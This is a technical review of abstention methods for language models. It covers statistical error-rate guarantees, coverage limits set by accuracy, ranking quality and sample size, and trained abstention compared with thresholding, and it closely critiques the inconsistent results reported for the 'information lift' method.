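The paper concludes that label noise makes the method more cautious, not less safe. That is true of random flips, which turn many right answers into apparent errors and only a few errors into apparent successes. If 10% of labels are flipped, even a perfect system appears to be wrong 10% of the time, so no threshold should pass at a 10% error target except by luck. Flipping 2% of labels does the same at a 2% target. The conclusion doesn't extend to a lenient grader, whose mistakes mostly make the system look better than it is.

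Model graders are probably not random in this sense. A grader that shares the answering model's false beliefs will tend to approve the errors those beliefs cause. In their question-answering experiments, Lee and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to produce the feedback, and it agreed with human graders on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. If the disagreement rate were the same among accepted answers, a measured error rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 1.7%, if the grader's only mistakes were marking correct answers wrong, to 18.3%, if its only mistakes were marking wrong answers correct. The agreement rate combines these two kinds of mistake, so a developer needs to count them separately, as in the bound for selective generation.

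With live users, the person who asked the question also grades the answer. Someone who doesn't know the right answer may well give a thumbs up to a wrong one that reads fluently. A method such as ExAUL then controls the rate of complaints, which could be much lower than the rate of errors.

### Reusing the calibration set

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same calibration set. For each prompt, the system accepts 400 answers and its true selective risk is just above 2%. Each prompt has a 4.1% chance of passing the test by producing three or fewer errors. If the results were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. The prompts are tested on the same questions, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but the developer could no longer claim a failure probability of 5%. The same problem arises from trying several scores, models or rounds of thresholds.

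Readers can't detect this problem from the final numbers. The only evidence is a record of how often someone looked at the calibration labels, so developers should keep one. If they know about all 20 attempts, they can apply a Bonferroni correction, but at delta/20 the test allows no errors among 400 answers. A system with a true selective risk of 0.5% would then pass 13% of the time, compared with 86% without the correction. Developers usually lose less by doing all the tuning on development data and opening the calibration set once.

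Error rates can also exceed their targets when the threshold is chosen with no margin. Phillips and colleagues picked the most permissive threshold whose measured error rate met the target. With entropy-based scores, Ministral 8B's error rate on new biomedical questions was well above the strictest targets. The procedure never provided a valid guarantee, so none failed. Part of the gap may also arise because the paper's calibration measure substitutes the model's overall error rate when a threshold accepts nothing.

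### Updating the system

Changing the prompt or the model voids the guarantee, but not every change does harm. The HG-CRC paper changed the prompt for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, first keeping the old threshold and then recalibrating with examples from the new prompt.

| Prompt | Coverage, old threshold | Selective risk, old threshold | Coverage, recalibrated | Selective risk, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
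| Original | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal wording | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.4% | 20.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The formal wording did no harm, but the reasoning prompt raised the error rate to twice what the user had agreed to. According to the paper, reasoning spread out the model's probabilities more, which lowered its confidence even on right answers. That would explain the fall in coverage but not the rise in errors. For selective risk to rise at a fixed threshold, answers with the same confidence score must have become less reliable.

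Recalibration brought the error rate back within the target but lowered coverage by 31 points. The paper estimates that a few hundred new labels are enough to recalibrate for a 10% error target. A 2% target would need more.

Coverage can be measured without labels, so it can serve as an early warning. The reasoning prompt, for example, reduced it by almost 20 points. But coverage is only a rough signal, because the formal prompt also changed it by three points without much effect on errors. It would not change at all if a model became wrong more often at the same confidence.

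A developer who uses a model through an online service may not know when the model changes. Requesting a fixed version helps if the provider offers one. Otherwise, the developer can send the same few hundred questions every day and compare the answers and scores with the originals. If they have clearly changed, the guarantee does not apply until someone recalibrates the system.

### Groups that the average hides

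A selective risk of r limits the error rate only to r/g for a group that receives a share g of the answers. At a 2% target, a group that receives 5% of the answers could have a 40% error rate, and a group that receives 2% could get only wrong answers.

Abstention can widen such gaps. Suppose 900 questions come from a large group and 100 from a small one. At first the system answers every question and makes 90 errors in the large group and 20 in the small one. After the developer raises the confidence threshold, 400 answers remain in the large group, of which 2 are wrong. In the small group, 20 remain and 10 are wrong, because the model often has high confidence in its wrong answers for that group. Overall selective risk falls from 11% to 2.9%, while the small group's error rate rises from 20% to 50%. Jones and co-authors found in 2021 that selective classification can magnify differences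 in accuracy between groups, and that accuracy for some groups can fall as the system abstains more.

To notice this, the developer has to record which group each question belongs to and grade enough answers from each. A separate guarantee for every group takes many more labels. With ten groups, a 2% target and an overall delta of 5%, each group needs 263 accepted answers without an error, or 2,630 in total. A single guarantee over everyone needs 149.

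HG-CRC arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within a subject. It divides delta among all the groups and calibrates the smallest groups first. If a group's threshold rejects a question, or the group has no certificate, the method tries the question again under the wider group's threshold. It calibrates that wider threshold only on the questions left over, which tend to be harder.

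On ARC-Challenge, this eliminated violations of the 10% target in 500 splits for two of the three models, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma-3-4B. For Qwen, dividing delta among the groups accounted for about 11 of the 37 points lost. These experiments used the version that calibrates every level on the same data, which has only an approximate guarantee. Splitting the data between levels restores an exact guarantee, and in a separate comparison it lowered coverage by a further 0.6 to 5.5 points.

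The groups in this test were difficulty levels based on the model's own confidence. Groups of people are harder to protect, because the system needs information about who is asking or what the question is about, and the developer has to define the groups in advance. A guarantee for each topic doesn't protect speakers of a minority language if nobody defined groups by language.

### Errors that do more harm

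Selective risk doesn't measure how harmful each error is, as the warfarin example showed. If the questions change, the errors can become more harmful without becoming more numerous, and an audit that records only whether each answer was right or wrong would miss this.

A separate limit on dangerous errors is clearer than a limit on average harm. If a dangerous answer counts as 1 and a minor slip as 0.1, a certified average of at most 2% still allows minor slips in 20% of answers with no dangerous ones, or dangerous advice in 2% with no slips. With a separate limit, graders have to mark severity as well as correctness, and the limit will usually have to be much stricter than 2%. To certify at most one dangerous error per 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, a developer needs 2,995 accepted answers with no dangerous errors, about 20 times as many as for the 2% target.

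## How much must a model abstain to reach a given error rate?

An abstaining system loses coverage for three reasons. Some of the model's answers are wrong, and the system has to withhold nearly all of them. The confidence score places some wrong answers above right ones, so the system has to withhold right answers too. A limited calibration set then forces the developer to aim below the target. (All invented examples and modelled coverage figures below are own arithmetic.)

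### The ceiling set by accuracy

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a perfect confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. At a target error rate of 2%, the system can return the 700 right answers and 14 wrong ones, because 14/714 is just under 2%. It has to abstain on the other 286 questions.

In general, if the model has accuracy a when it answers everything, right answers can't exceed a share a of all questions. They must also make up at least 1 − r of the answers returned. Therefore

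coverage ≤ a/(1 − r).

To meet a 2% target error rate, a model with 70% accuracy can answer at most 71.4% of questions, and a model with 90% accuracy can answer at most 91.8%. A model with an accuracy of 98% or more doesn't need to abstain. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so it could answer at most about 72% of them at this target.

The formula can also be used to check published claims by computing the accuracy they require. Akter and colleagues report an average coverage of 79.6% at 2% risk for information lift, which requires an average accuracy of at least 78%.

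Loosening the target error rate from 2% to 10% raises the maximum coverage of a model with 70% accuracy only from 71.4% to 77.8% of questions. Raising it much further requires better answers, for example from a stronger model or from documents that the model can consult.

### What imperfect ranking costs

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

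AUROC alone doesn't determine coverage, so calculating coverage also requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A simple one is that the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of right answers follow the same distribution shifted up by d. AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to d = 1.19, and 0.90 to d = 1.81.

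At threshold t, the system returns a share 1 − Φ(t − d) of the right answers and 1 − Φ(t) of the wrong ones. The developer lowers t until selective risk reaches the target. A 2% target gives the following coverage.

| AUROC | Accuracy 70% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.8% | 11.2% | 36.2% |
| 0.90 | 28.2% | 44.4% | 70.7% |
| 0.95 | 49.0% | 64.5% | 83.9% |
| 1 (the ceiling) | 71.4% | 81.6% | 91.8% |

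With an AUROC of 0.80 and 70% accuracy, a system can answer only about one question in 26 if it is to meet the target error rate. Out of 10,000 questions, the model gets 7,000 right and 3,000 wrong. To meet the target, the confidence threshold has to be 2.8 standard deviations above the average score of the wrong answers. About 8 wrong answers and 377 right ones score above that threshold, so about 2% of the answers given are wrong.

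Relaxing the error target raises coverage much more here than it raises the ceiling. For the same model and score, coverage is 18% at a 5% target and 43% at a 10% target. Accuracy also affects coverage more than it affects the ceiling, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to abstain on. With an AUROC of 0.80, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% increases coverage more than ninefold.

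Under the normal model, the ratio of right to wrong answers keeps growing in the upper tail, so some threshold meets any target error rate. This is optimistic, because real scores may not behave this way. Suppose 40% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones share the highest possible score, and every other right answer scores above every other wrong one. The AUROC is 0.96. At 70% accuracy, the group with the highest score has an error rate of 5.1%. The lowest selective risk any threshold can reach is 2.1%, when it admits all the right answers and only the wrong ones with the highest score, so a 2% target is out of reach.

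Semantic entropy can have this problem because many of its scores tie at zero. A developer with a strict target should therefore check for errors among the most confident answers, since those errors have little influence on the AUROC.

### The best possible ranking

A score can only use the evidence it has, such as the question, the answer, the model's probabilities and its internal activations. Heng and Soh derive the best use of this evidence from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the answer is right and that it is wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio,

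(how common this evidence is among right answers)/(how common it is among wrong answers).

Among all rules that keep the same share of right answers, the rule that accepts the answers with the highest ratios lets through the fewest wrong ones. The next table applies this rule to 1,000 hypothetical answers, 700 of them right. The evidence for each answer is whether the model gave it a high probability and whether repeated answers agreed.

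| Evidence | Right | Wrong | Likelihood ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High probability, answers agree | 350 | 6 | 25 | 1.7% |
| Low probability, answers agree | 140 | 15 | 4 | 9.7% |
| High probability, answers disagree | 105 | 90 | 0.5 | 46.2% |
| Low probability, answers disagree | 105 | 189 | 0.24 | 64.3% |

The first row has a ratio of 25 because it contains 50% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Accepting only this row gives 35.6% coverage at a selective risk of 1.7%. A score based on probability alone can't separate the first row from the third, so its selective risk is 17.4% at its strictest threshold.

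Ranking answers by their ratios gives the same order as ranking them by their probability of being right, because that probability rises with the ratio. A model's own probability for its answer would therefore be an optimal score if it were calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Heng and Soh prove this for classifiers. Any transformation of the score that preserves the order is equally good.

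Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh approximate it. One of their scores compares an input's distance to training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong. They rate the ranking each score produces on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. For a CLIP image classifier tested on ImageNet and six altered versions of it, the two-distance score averaged 0.225 on this scale, compared with 0.474 for a standard distance score.

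The gain for text was much smaller. On ratings of Amazon reviews, the classifier's highest probability scored 0.368, and the best combination with a new distance score reached 0.354. The paper left tests on large language models to future work, so its theory identifies the best score but doesn't show that a developer can get close to it for free-form answers.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real system falls below the ceiling by subtracting the accuracy of its returned answers from the accuracy a perfect ordering would give at the same coverage. They attribute this gap to five sources: questions whose answer the input doesn't determine, limits of the model, ranking errors, sampling noise, and a remainder that includes changes in the data.

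The published inequality needs correcting (own derivation). Its term for the model's limits compares the probability that the prediction is right with the probability that the label is 1, so a classifier that correctly predicts 0 with certainty gets the largest possible penalty. The sum of the terms can also be smaller than the gap it should bound. For example, a classifier that always predicts 1 is 30% accurate if the label is 1 with probability 60% on half of the inputs and never on the other half. A perfect ordering could then be 100% accurate at 30% coverage. If a bad score instead accepts only inputs from the second half, every answer is wrong and the gap is 100 points, but the terms for noise, model limits and ranking add up to 60.

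A simpler split divides the gap exactly into two parts. The first is the shortfall of the best ranking that the evidence allows, and the second is the shortfall of the actual score from that ranking. In the example, these are 40 and 60 points, and a better score can remove only the 60.

Rabanser and Papernot's practical conclusion doesn't depend on the flawed terms. Developers often recalibrate a score so that 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. If recalibration preserves the order of the answers, the same answers pass at every coverage level, so coverage at a given error rate doesn't change. Increasing it requires reordering the answers, which usually takes new evidence or a combination of several signals.

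### The finite-sample margin

Suppose a developer tests whether a preset threshold keeps the error rate below 2%, using 400 accepted answers and 95% confidence. The model can make at most three errors, an observed rate of 0.75%, and still pass the exact binomial test. To have a reasonable chance of passing, the developer has to choose a threshold stricter than one that just meets the target, with a true selective risk of about 0.75%.

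The table shows how much a model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 must abstain. Each row uses the coverage at which the true risk equals the highest observed error rate that would pass.

| Accepted answers | Errors tolerated | Observed rate | Coverage | Labelled questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 0.75% | 44.6% | about 900 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.20% | 57.2% | about 1,750 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 1.63% | 65.3% | about 6,100 |
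| 10,000 | 176 | 1.76% | 67.4% | about 14,800 |
| Unlimited | | 2.00% | 70.7% | |

With 400 accepted answers, the margin reduces coverage by 26 points, while the ceiling reduces this model's coverage by 8 points and imperfect ranking reduces it by 21. The first extra labels increase coverage the most. Going from about 900 labelled questions to 1,750 adds almost 13 points, while going from 6,100 to 14,800 adds two.

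The 44.6% coverage figure is optimistic, because a system with a true risk of 0.75% passes the test only about 65% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it needs a true risk of about 0.44%, which reduces coverage to 31%. A developer with only 500 labelled questions also risks failing the test. A threshold that accepts 150 of them has a true risk of 0.41% but passes only if none of the 150 answers is wrong, which happens 54% of the time.

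The margin removes a larger share of coverage when the ranking is weak. With 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90, tightening the risk from 2% to 0.75% lowers coverage from 28.2% to 12.6%. With an AUROC of 0.80, it lowers coverage from 3.8% to 0.4%, and the developer would need nearly 100,000 labelled questions to collect 400 accepted answers. Improving the model or the score is then almost certainly a better use of money than labelling.

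### A limit set by information

The amount of information the evidence carries about whether an answer is right also limits coverage. Let e be the base error, the error rate when the model answers everything, and let r be a target error rate below e. Suppose the mutual information between the evidence and correctness is at most κ nats.

The decision to answer or abstain depends only on the evidence, so it can't carry more information about correctness than the evidence does. It splits the questions into an answered share c with error rate r and a withheld share 1 − c with some higher error rate s. The information in the decision is

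c × kl(r‖e) + (1 − c) × kl(s‖e),

where kl(r‖e) = r·ln(r/e) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − e)) is the binary KL divergence. This sum is at most κ, and neither term is negative. Dropping the second term gives

coverage ≤ κ/kl(r‖e).

A selective risk below r only makes the limit stricter. The divisor equals HallBayes's required budget when q is the base accuracy.

For a base error of 30% and a target of 2%, the divergence is 0.276 nats, so 0.1 nats of evidence limits coverage to 36%. Keeping the second term, with s = (e − cr)/(1 − c), tightens this limit to 29%. The tighter limit is the best possible, because a yes-or-no signal with error rates r and s would reach it.

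Reaching the limit also requires the right kind of information. At 70% accuracy, the normal score with an AUROC of 0.80 carries about 0.13 nats. A yes-or-no signal with the same amount of information could support 35% coverage, but the normal score supports only 3.8%. Most of the normal score's information separates doubtful answers from slightly less doubtful ones, which helps little at a target error rate of 2%.

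Akter and colleagues give a different upper limit on coverage, √κ/(1 − 2r), in the current version of their paper on information lift. For κ = 0.1 nats and a target error rate of r = 2%, the limit is 33%, so the system would have to abstain on at least 67% of questions.

This formula is wrong in general because it leaves out the base error. A model that is wrong 1% of the time meets a 2% target by answering everything, even with no evidence, but the formula gives zero coverage when κ is zero. The formula can also fail when the base error is well above the target. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a signal picks out 70% of its answers with an error rate of 2%. The signal carries 0.077 nats, so the formula would limit coverage to 29%, although the system can answer 70% of the questions at that error rate.

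The first version reversed the dependence. It stated that a system must abstain on at least a share of inputs proportional to √κ, so a system with better evidence would have to abstain more. It also reported that the experiments had confirmed this bound.

### Trained abstention and thresholds

A developer can train the model to say "I don't know" instead of adding a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches at matched coverage in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They measure how often a trained model answers, set the threshold of a model without this training so that it answers equally often, and compare the two models' selective risk.

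They also separate two ways in which training can lower risk. Let c again be coverage and e the base error before training. Then

selective risk = e/c − G − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

G is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, as a share of the answers returned. D is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, the model returns 700 answers, with a net 35 corrected, and abstains on 300 questions, 240 of which the original model would have got wrong. That leaves 400 − 35 − 240 = 125 errors in 700 answers, a selective risk of 17.9%.

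Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of factual questions without access to documents. The language model gpt-oss-20b graded the answers. They trained the models with TruthRL, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models abstained on were ones the original models got wrong. Thresholding the original model's log-probability gave only 59.5%, but thresholding semantic entropy gave 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G of about 5%.

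This suggests training the model only to be accurate and then adding a threshold, a combination that Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. They scored answers with either semantic entropy or a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict correctness. With the probe, TAPS had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Its risk was also 8.1 points lower than that of R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, two other methods that train models to abstain.

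The advantage over TruthRL is small, but a threshold can also be adjusted freely to meet a fixed target error rate. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings, so a developer who needs a lower error rate can't simply change the reward to make such a model abstain more.

Training for accuracy can also worsen the ranking among the most confident answers, which matters most for a strict error target. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B with semantic entropy had a selective risk of 19.8% at 14.7% coverage before training and 36.9% after. The probe, which the researchers refitted after training, improved from 28.2% to 23.8%. A developer who retrains the model should therefore refit the score as well as recalibrate the threshold.

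### What published AUROCs imply

Phillips and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC for small open models, with a language model as the grader. The next table lists some of their figures. Its last column gives the coverage estimated from those figures with the normal model for a 2% error target, before any finite-sample margin.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Ceiling | AUROC and score | Modelled coverage |
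|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 64.2% | 65.5% | 0.884, semantic entropy | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 52.3% | 53.4% | 0.910, entropy and probe | 14% |
| Ministral 8B, TriviaQA | 71.5% | 73.0% | 0.823, semantic entropy | 8% |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | 50.3% | 51.3% | 0.811, semantic entropy | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MedicalQA | 17.3% | 17.7% | 0.789, entropy and probe | near 0% |

On TriviaQA, Ministral is the most accurate of the three models but has the lowest modelled coverage, because its score ranks answers less well. These estimates are rough because each test set had only about 150 questions. The standard error of Ministral's AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.036. Lowering the AUROC by that much reduces the modelled coverage from 8% to 3%, and raising it by that much increases the coverage to 17%. A difference of a few hundredths between two published AUROCs is therefore weak evidence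 of which score would give more coverage at a 2% error rate.

### Measured coverage

Most measured results from 2025 and 2026 have error rates well above a 2% target at useful coverage. The last column of the table shows whether each figure comes with a claimed guarantee.

| Study | Model and questions | Grader | Coverage | Selective risk | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA, TAPS with semantic entropy | gpt-oss-20b | 46.0% | 2.1% | None |
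| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA, TAPS with probe | gpt-oss-20b | 90.1% | 10.8% | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions, TAPS with probe | gpt-oss-20b | 50.5% | 33.3% | None |
| Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* | Eleven models, TruthfulQA multiple choice | Answer key | 87.6% | 10.3% | None |
| Şenol | Five models, Natural Questions | Answer matching by meaning | 83.0% | 33.0% | None |
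| Davidov and colleagues | Phi-3, OlympiadBench | Check of final answer | 10% | 36% | None |
| Dong and Shinnou | Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | Similarity to reference | 62.1% | 4.0% | Claimed for 5% |

The models, questions and graders differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking of methods. Dong and Shinnou's claim also depends on a threshold rule that their theorem doesn't cover.

Şenol uses only prompting. The model lists the pieces of information it needs, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average is at least 0.90. This lowered the error rate among answered TruthfulQA questions to 10.3%, from 13.1% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The ordinary prompt got 31.3% of the declined questions wrong, more than twice the 13.1% expected from declining at random, but it got over two thirds of them right.

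On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 86.9%, a perfect ordering at the same 87.6% coverage would have had a selective risk of only 0.8%, so the main problem was the ordering. On Natural Questions, where accuracy was 58.8%, even a perfect ordering at the same 83.0% coverage would have had a risk of 29.2%, fairly close to the measured 33.0%. The system was answering far too many of those questions for its accuracy. These comparisons are approximate, because the prompts can change the answers as well as select among them.

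When asked directly, Mistral 7B answered 89.1% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 89.0%. Six other models got between 89.0% and 89.2%. Models of such different sizes would normally differ more. One possible cause is that the answer key is wrong for a shared set of questions, in which case no confidence score could bring the measured error rate near 2%. The paper doesn't establish whether this is the cause.

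Davidov and colleagues stop a solution when it seems unlikely to succeed. Phi-3 solved 16% of the mathematics problems when it answered them all. At 10% coverage, 64% of its answers were right with their method, compared with 34% for the competing methods. With a perfect ranking of solutions by their chance of success, all of the answers at that coverage would have been right.

The figure closest to a 2% target is the 2.1% for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the lowest risk in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison. They set the threshold for this result to match another model's coverage, not to meet a risk target. The result couldn't support a 2% certificate, because the observed error rate is above 2%, but it could plausibly support a 5% one. If the developer fixed the threshold and then found no more than five errors among 208 newly labelled answers, the exact bound on the error rate would be at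 most 5%. At 46% coverage, getting 208 answers takes about 450 labelled questions.

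## Do the reported results show that information lift reduces abstention?

Recent systems that come close to a 2% error rate on factual questions tend to answer only about half of them. Akter and colleagues report that information lift answers 77.0% on average at a 2% target, using models released in 2023. If that result holds up, lift would be a useful ranking score even though the theorem behind it doesn't limit the error rate. (All recalculations from the published tables are own arithmetic.)

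### The comparison

The experiment compared lift with eleven other methods on eight datasets, using GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The other methods included entropy, semantic entropy, ensembles, conformal prediction and SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against resampled ones. According to the paper, every method had the same 500 calibration examples, and the baselines got the same tuning as lift.

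| Dataset | Examples | Coverage, lift | Coverage, entropy | Coverage, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 3,610 | 82.1% | 70.3% | 73.8% (adaptive conformal) |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 78.4% | 65.7% | 67.3% (calibrated selective) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 75.2% | 62.4% | 64.8% (calibrated selective) |
| SciQA | 12,726 | 84.7% | 73.1% | 75.1% (calibrated selective) |
| MultiRC | 5,825 | 80.3% | 68.2% | 70.2% (calibrated selective) |
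| BioASQ | 2,747 | 77.1% | 64.9% | 68.2% (adaptive conformal) |
| XSum | 2,362 | 72.4% | 59.8% | 63.7% (adaptive conformal) |
| HumanEval-lite | 164 | 65.8% | 52.4% | 57.2% (self-verification) |
| Average | | 77.0% | 64.6% | 67.5% |

The paper's headline 10.0-point lead is over calibrated selective classification, which averages 67.0%. Adaptive conformal prediction is the strongest baseline on three datasets but doesn't appear in the paper's full results table, so its scores on the other five are missing. Comparing against the best baseline on each dataset reduces the lead only slightly, to 9.5 points.

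Lift's lead over entropy varies little across the eight datasets, from 11.6 to 13.4 points, although the tasks range from trivia to news summaries to computer code. Akter and colleagues write that lift helps most with multi-hop questions and scientific reasoning, but its lead is smallest on SciQA, the science dataset.

The first version of the paper covered six of these datasets, and Akter and colleagues wrote in its abstract that lift reduces abstention by 12–15% at the same risk. On those six, the entropy baseline abstained on 32.6% of questions on average and lift on 20.4%, a fall of 12.2 percentage points, or 37%. Compared with SelfCheckGPT, the fall is 15.2 points, so "12–15%" probably means percentage points relative to these two baselines. The wording understates the reported effect, because a reader who took it as a relative reduction would expect abstention to fall only from 32.6%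 to about 28%.

### One number with several meanings

The 82.1% on NQ-Open is a mean over three model families in the first version, but the figure for GPT-4 alone in the later one. A table on calibration size also lists 82.1%, labeled as an average across datasets, although that average is 77.0%.

A table on running time lists coverage at 2% risk by model: 82.1% for GPT-4, 77.1% for LLaMA-2 and 75.2% for Mistral. It doesn't name a dataset. If all three figures were for NQ-Open, their mean would be 78.1%, which contradicts the first version. They also match, to the decimal, the full table's results for NQ-Open, BioASQ and TruthfulQA. Perhaps each row pairs a different model with a different dataset, in which case the table doesn't compare the models at all. (The same table puts the cost of certification for LLaMA-2 at 28% of the model's own cost, while the text says that the overhead stays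 below 20%.)

HumanEval-lite contains only 164 problems, so the calibration set cannot have included 500 of them. The scores for the self-verification baseline also differ between two of the paper's tables.

### The accuracy these results require

The paper doesn't name a grader, which matters a great deal for a dataset like XSum, where someone has to decide what counts as a wrong summary. It also doesn't report the models' accuracy when they answer every question, so readers have to infer a minimum from the coverage. For Mistral 7B to answer 75.2% of questions at a 2% error rate, it must get at least 73.7% of all questions right when it answers everything.

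That is far above what the model's developers found on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of about 29% without access to documents. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports about 44% at best for its largest model. With perfect ranking, these accuracies would allow coverage of about 29% and 45%, respectively, at a 2% target.

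Mistral's 75.2% may instead be for TruthfulQA, which would make it possible, since Şenol measured an accuracy of 89.1% for Mistral 7B on a multiple-choice version of that test. The first version's claim for NQ-Open is harder to defend. The paper reports a mean coverage of 82.1% for the three models, but the mean could not have exceeded about 58% even if GPT-4 had answered every question correctly.

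Higher accuracy could narrow this gap. Including documents in the prompt would raise accuracy, but the paper's question-answering template contains only a question and an answer. A more lenient grader would also raise it, though by an uncertain amount, because the developers' figures come from matching the answer's exact wording. With answers matched by meaning, the five models that Şenol tested on Natural Questions had an accuracy of 58.8%, which would still limit coverage to 60%.

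### What the test sets can resolve

Akter and colleagues say they tested on 15% of each dataset. For NQ-Open, that is about 541 questions, of which the system would answer about 444. The reported risk of 1.8% would then mean eight errors, with a 95% interval for the true risk of about 0.8% to 3.5%. A ninth error would have put the measured rate above the 2% target. An exact binomial bound would certify a 2% risk from 444 answers only if the system made at most three errors.

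The TruthfulQA test set has about 123 questions, of which about 92 are answered, so two errors would exceed the 2% target. The HumanEval-lite test set has about 25 problems, of which about 16 are answered. One wrong answer there gives an error rate of 6%, so the measured rate on a single pass can be 2% or less only if there are no errors.

The paper reports coverage of 65.8% on HumanEval-lite, plus or minus 2.3 points. With 25 problems, the sampling error alone is about 19 points in either direction, and it would be about 7 points even if all 164 problems had been used for testing. The published margins come from three runs and may describe how much the result varied between them. That variation is a poor guide to how the method would do on other problems, particularly if the runs shared the same test questions.

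Comparing two methods on the same questions removes some of this noise, so a ten-point lead on the larger datasets could be real. But the full table gives only coverage, not each baseline's measured risk, so a reader can't tell whether the baselines abstained more because they ranked answers worse or because their thresholds were stricter.

### Results that don't fit the method

In the paper's results, coverage falls when the method has fewer labels, but the error rate among the answers rises. A method with a valid guarantee should abstain more when it has fewer labels, which should lower the error rate as well as coverage.

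| Calibration examples | Coverage, NQ-Open | Risk, NQ-Open | Coverage, "across datasets" | Risk, "across datasets" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.2% | 2.4% | | |
| 25 | 71.8% | 2.1% | | |
| 50 | 75.4% | 1.9% | 73.2% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 77.9% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 82.1% | 1.8% | 82.1% | 1.8% |

The excesses over 2% are small enough to be sampling noise. The coverage is harder to explain, because the published algorithm should produce the opposite trend. It sets the threshold further below the mean lift when the calibration set is small. With the paper's parameters for GPT-4 on NQ-Open and roughly normal lifts, the system would answer about 79% of questions after 10 calibration examples and 54% after 500. The reported thresholds must have come from somewhere else, most likely the tuning on validation data that the paper also describes.

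Changing the skeleton should likewise reduce coverage but keep the error rate within its limit. The paper reports results for five weights in the skeleton objective and four smoothing temperatures. Six of these nine settings had a measured risk above 2%, with a maximum of 2.8%.

One of the temperatures is 1.0, where the paper reports 74.2% coverage and 2.3% risk. Smoothing at a temperature of 1 leaves every probability unchanged. If the skeleton is a smoothed copy of the model, as it is at the start of the paper's optimisation, the two are identical and every lift is zero. All answers then tie, and no threshold can select 74.2% of them. The result makes sense only if the skeleton is a smoothed copy of some other distribution, such as the model's predictions without the question, and the paper doesn't make this clear.

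The reported correlations are also puzzling. Lift correlates with semantic entropy at 0.52, with ordinary entropy at 0.34 and with the model's highest probability at −0.41. If these figures are correct, lift tends to be high when the model is unsure, so a rule that answers at high lift would favour the answers that the entropy methods reject. The correlations are moderate, and the paper may contain a reversed sign. It presents the figures as evidence that lift captures something the other scores miss. That could be true, but the direction of the correlations still needs an explanation.

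Even if the results are taken at face value, lift's advantage depends on how many token probabilities the model's provider reveals. On NQ-Open, semantic entropy reaches 71.2% coverage using only sampled text. Lift reaches 75.4% when the provider reveals the ten most likely tokens, but only 67.3% when it reveals five. The paper doesn't explain where its full-vocabulary probabilities for GPT-4 came from. It also doesn't explain the ensemble baseline, which it describes as five to seven independently trained models. Outsiders can't train several copies of GPT-4, and the whole project used only 200 hours of GPU time.

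### The blocked critical errors

Information lift blocked 96% of the 100 harmful biomedical errors, while entropy-based methods blocked 18% to 31%. Two medical professionals rated the harm independently and agreed closely, but the set includes only answers to which the model gave a probability above 0.7.

Selecting cases this way puts entropy at a disadvantage. Entropy is usually low when the model gives one answer a high probability, so the test set consists largely of errors that entropy is bound to miss. An extended version with 500 cases has the same bias, because its cases were drawn from areas where entropy and SelfCheckGPT were known to fail confidently. On these cases, lift blocked 94% to 97% of the errors, while the baselines blocked 19% to 29%.

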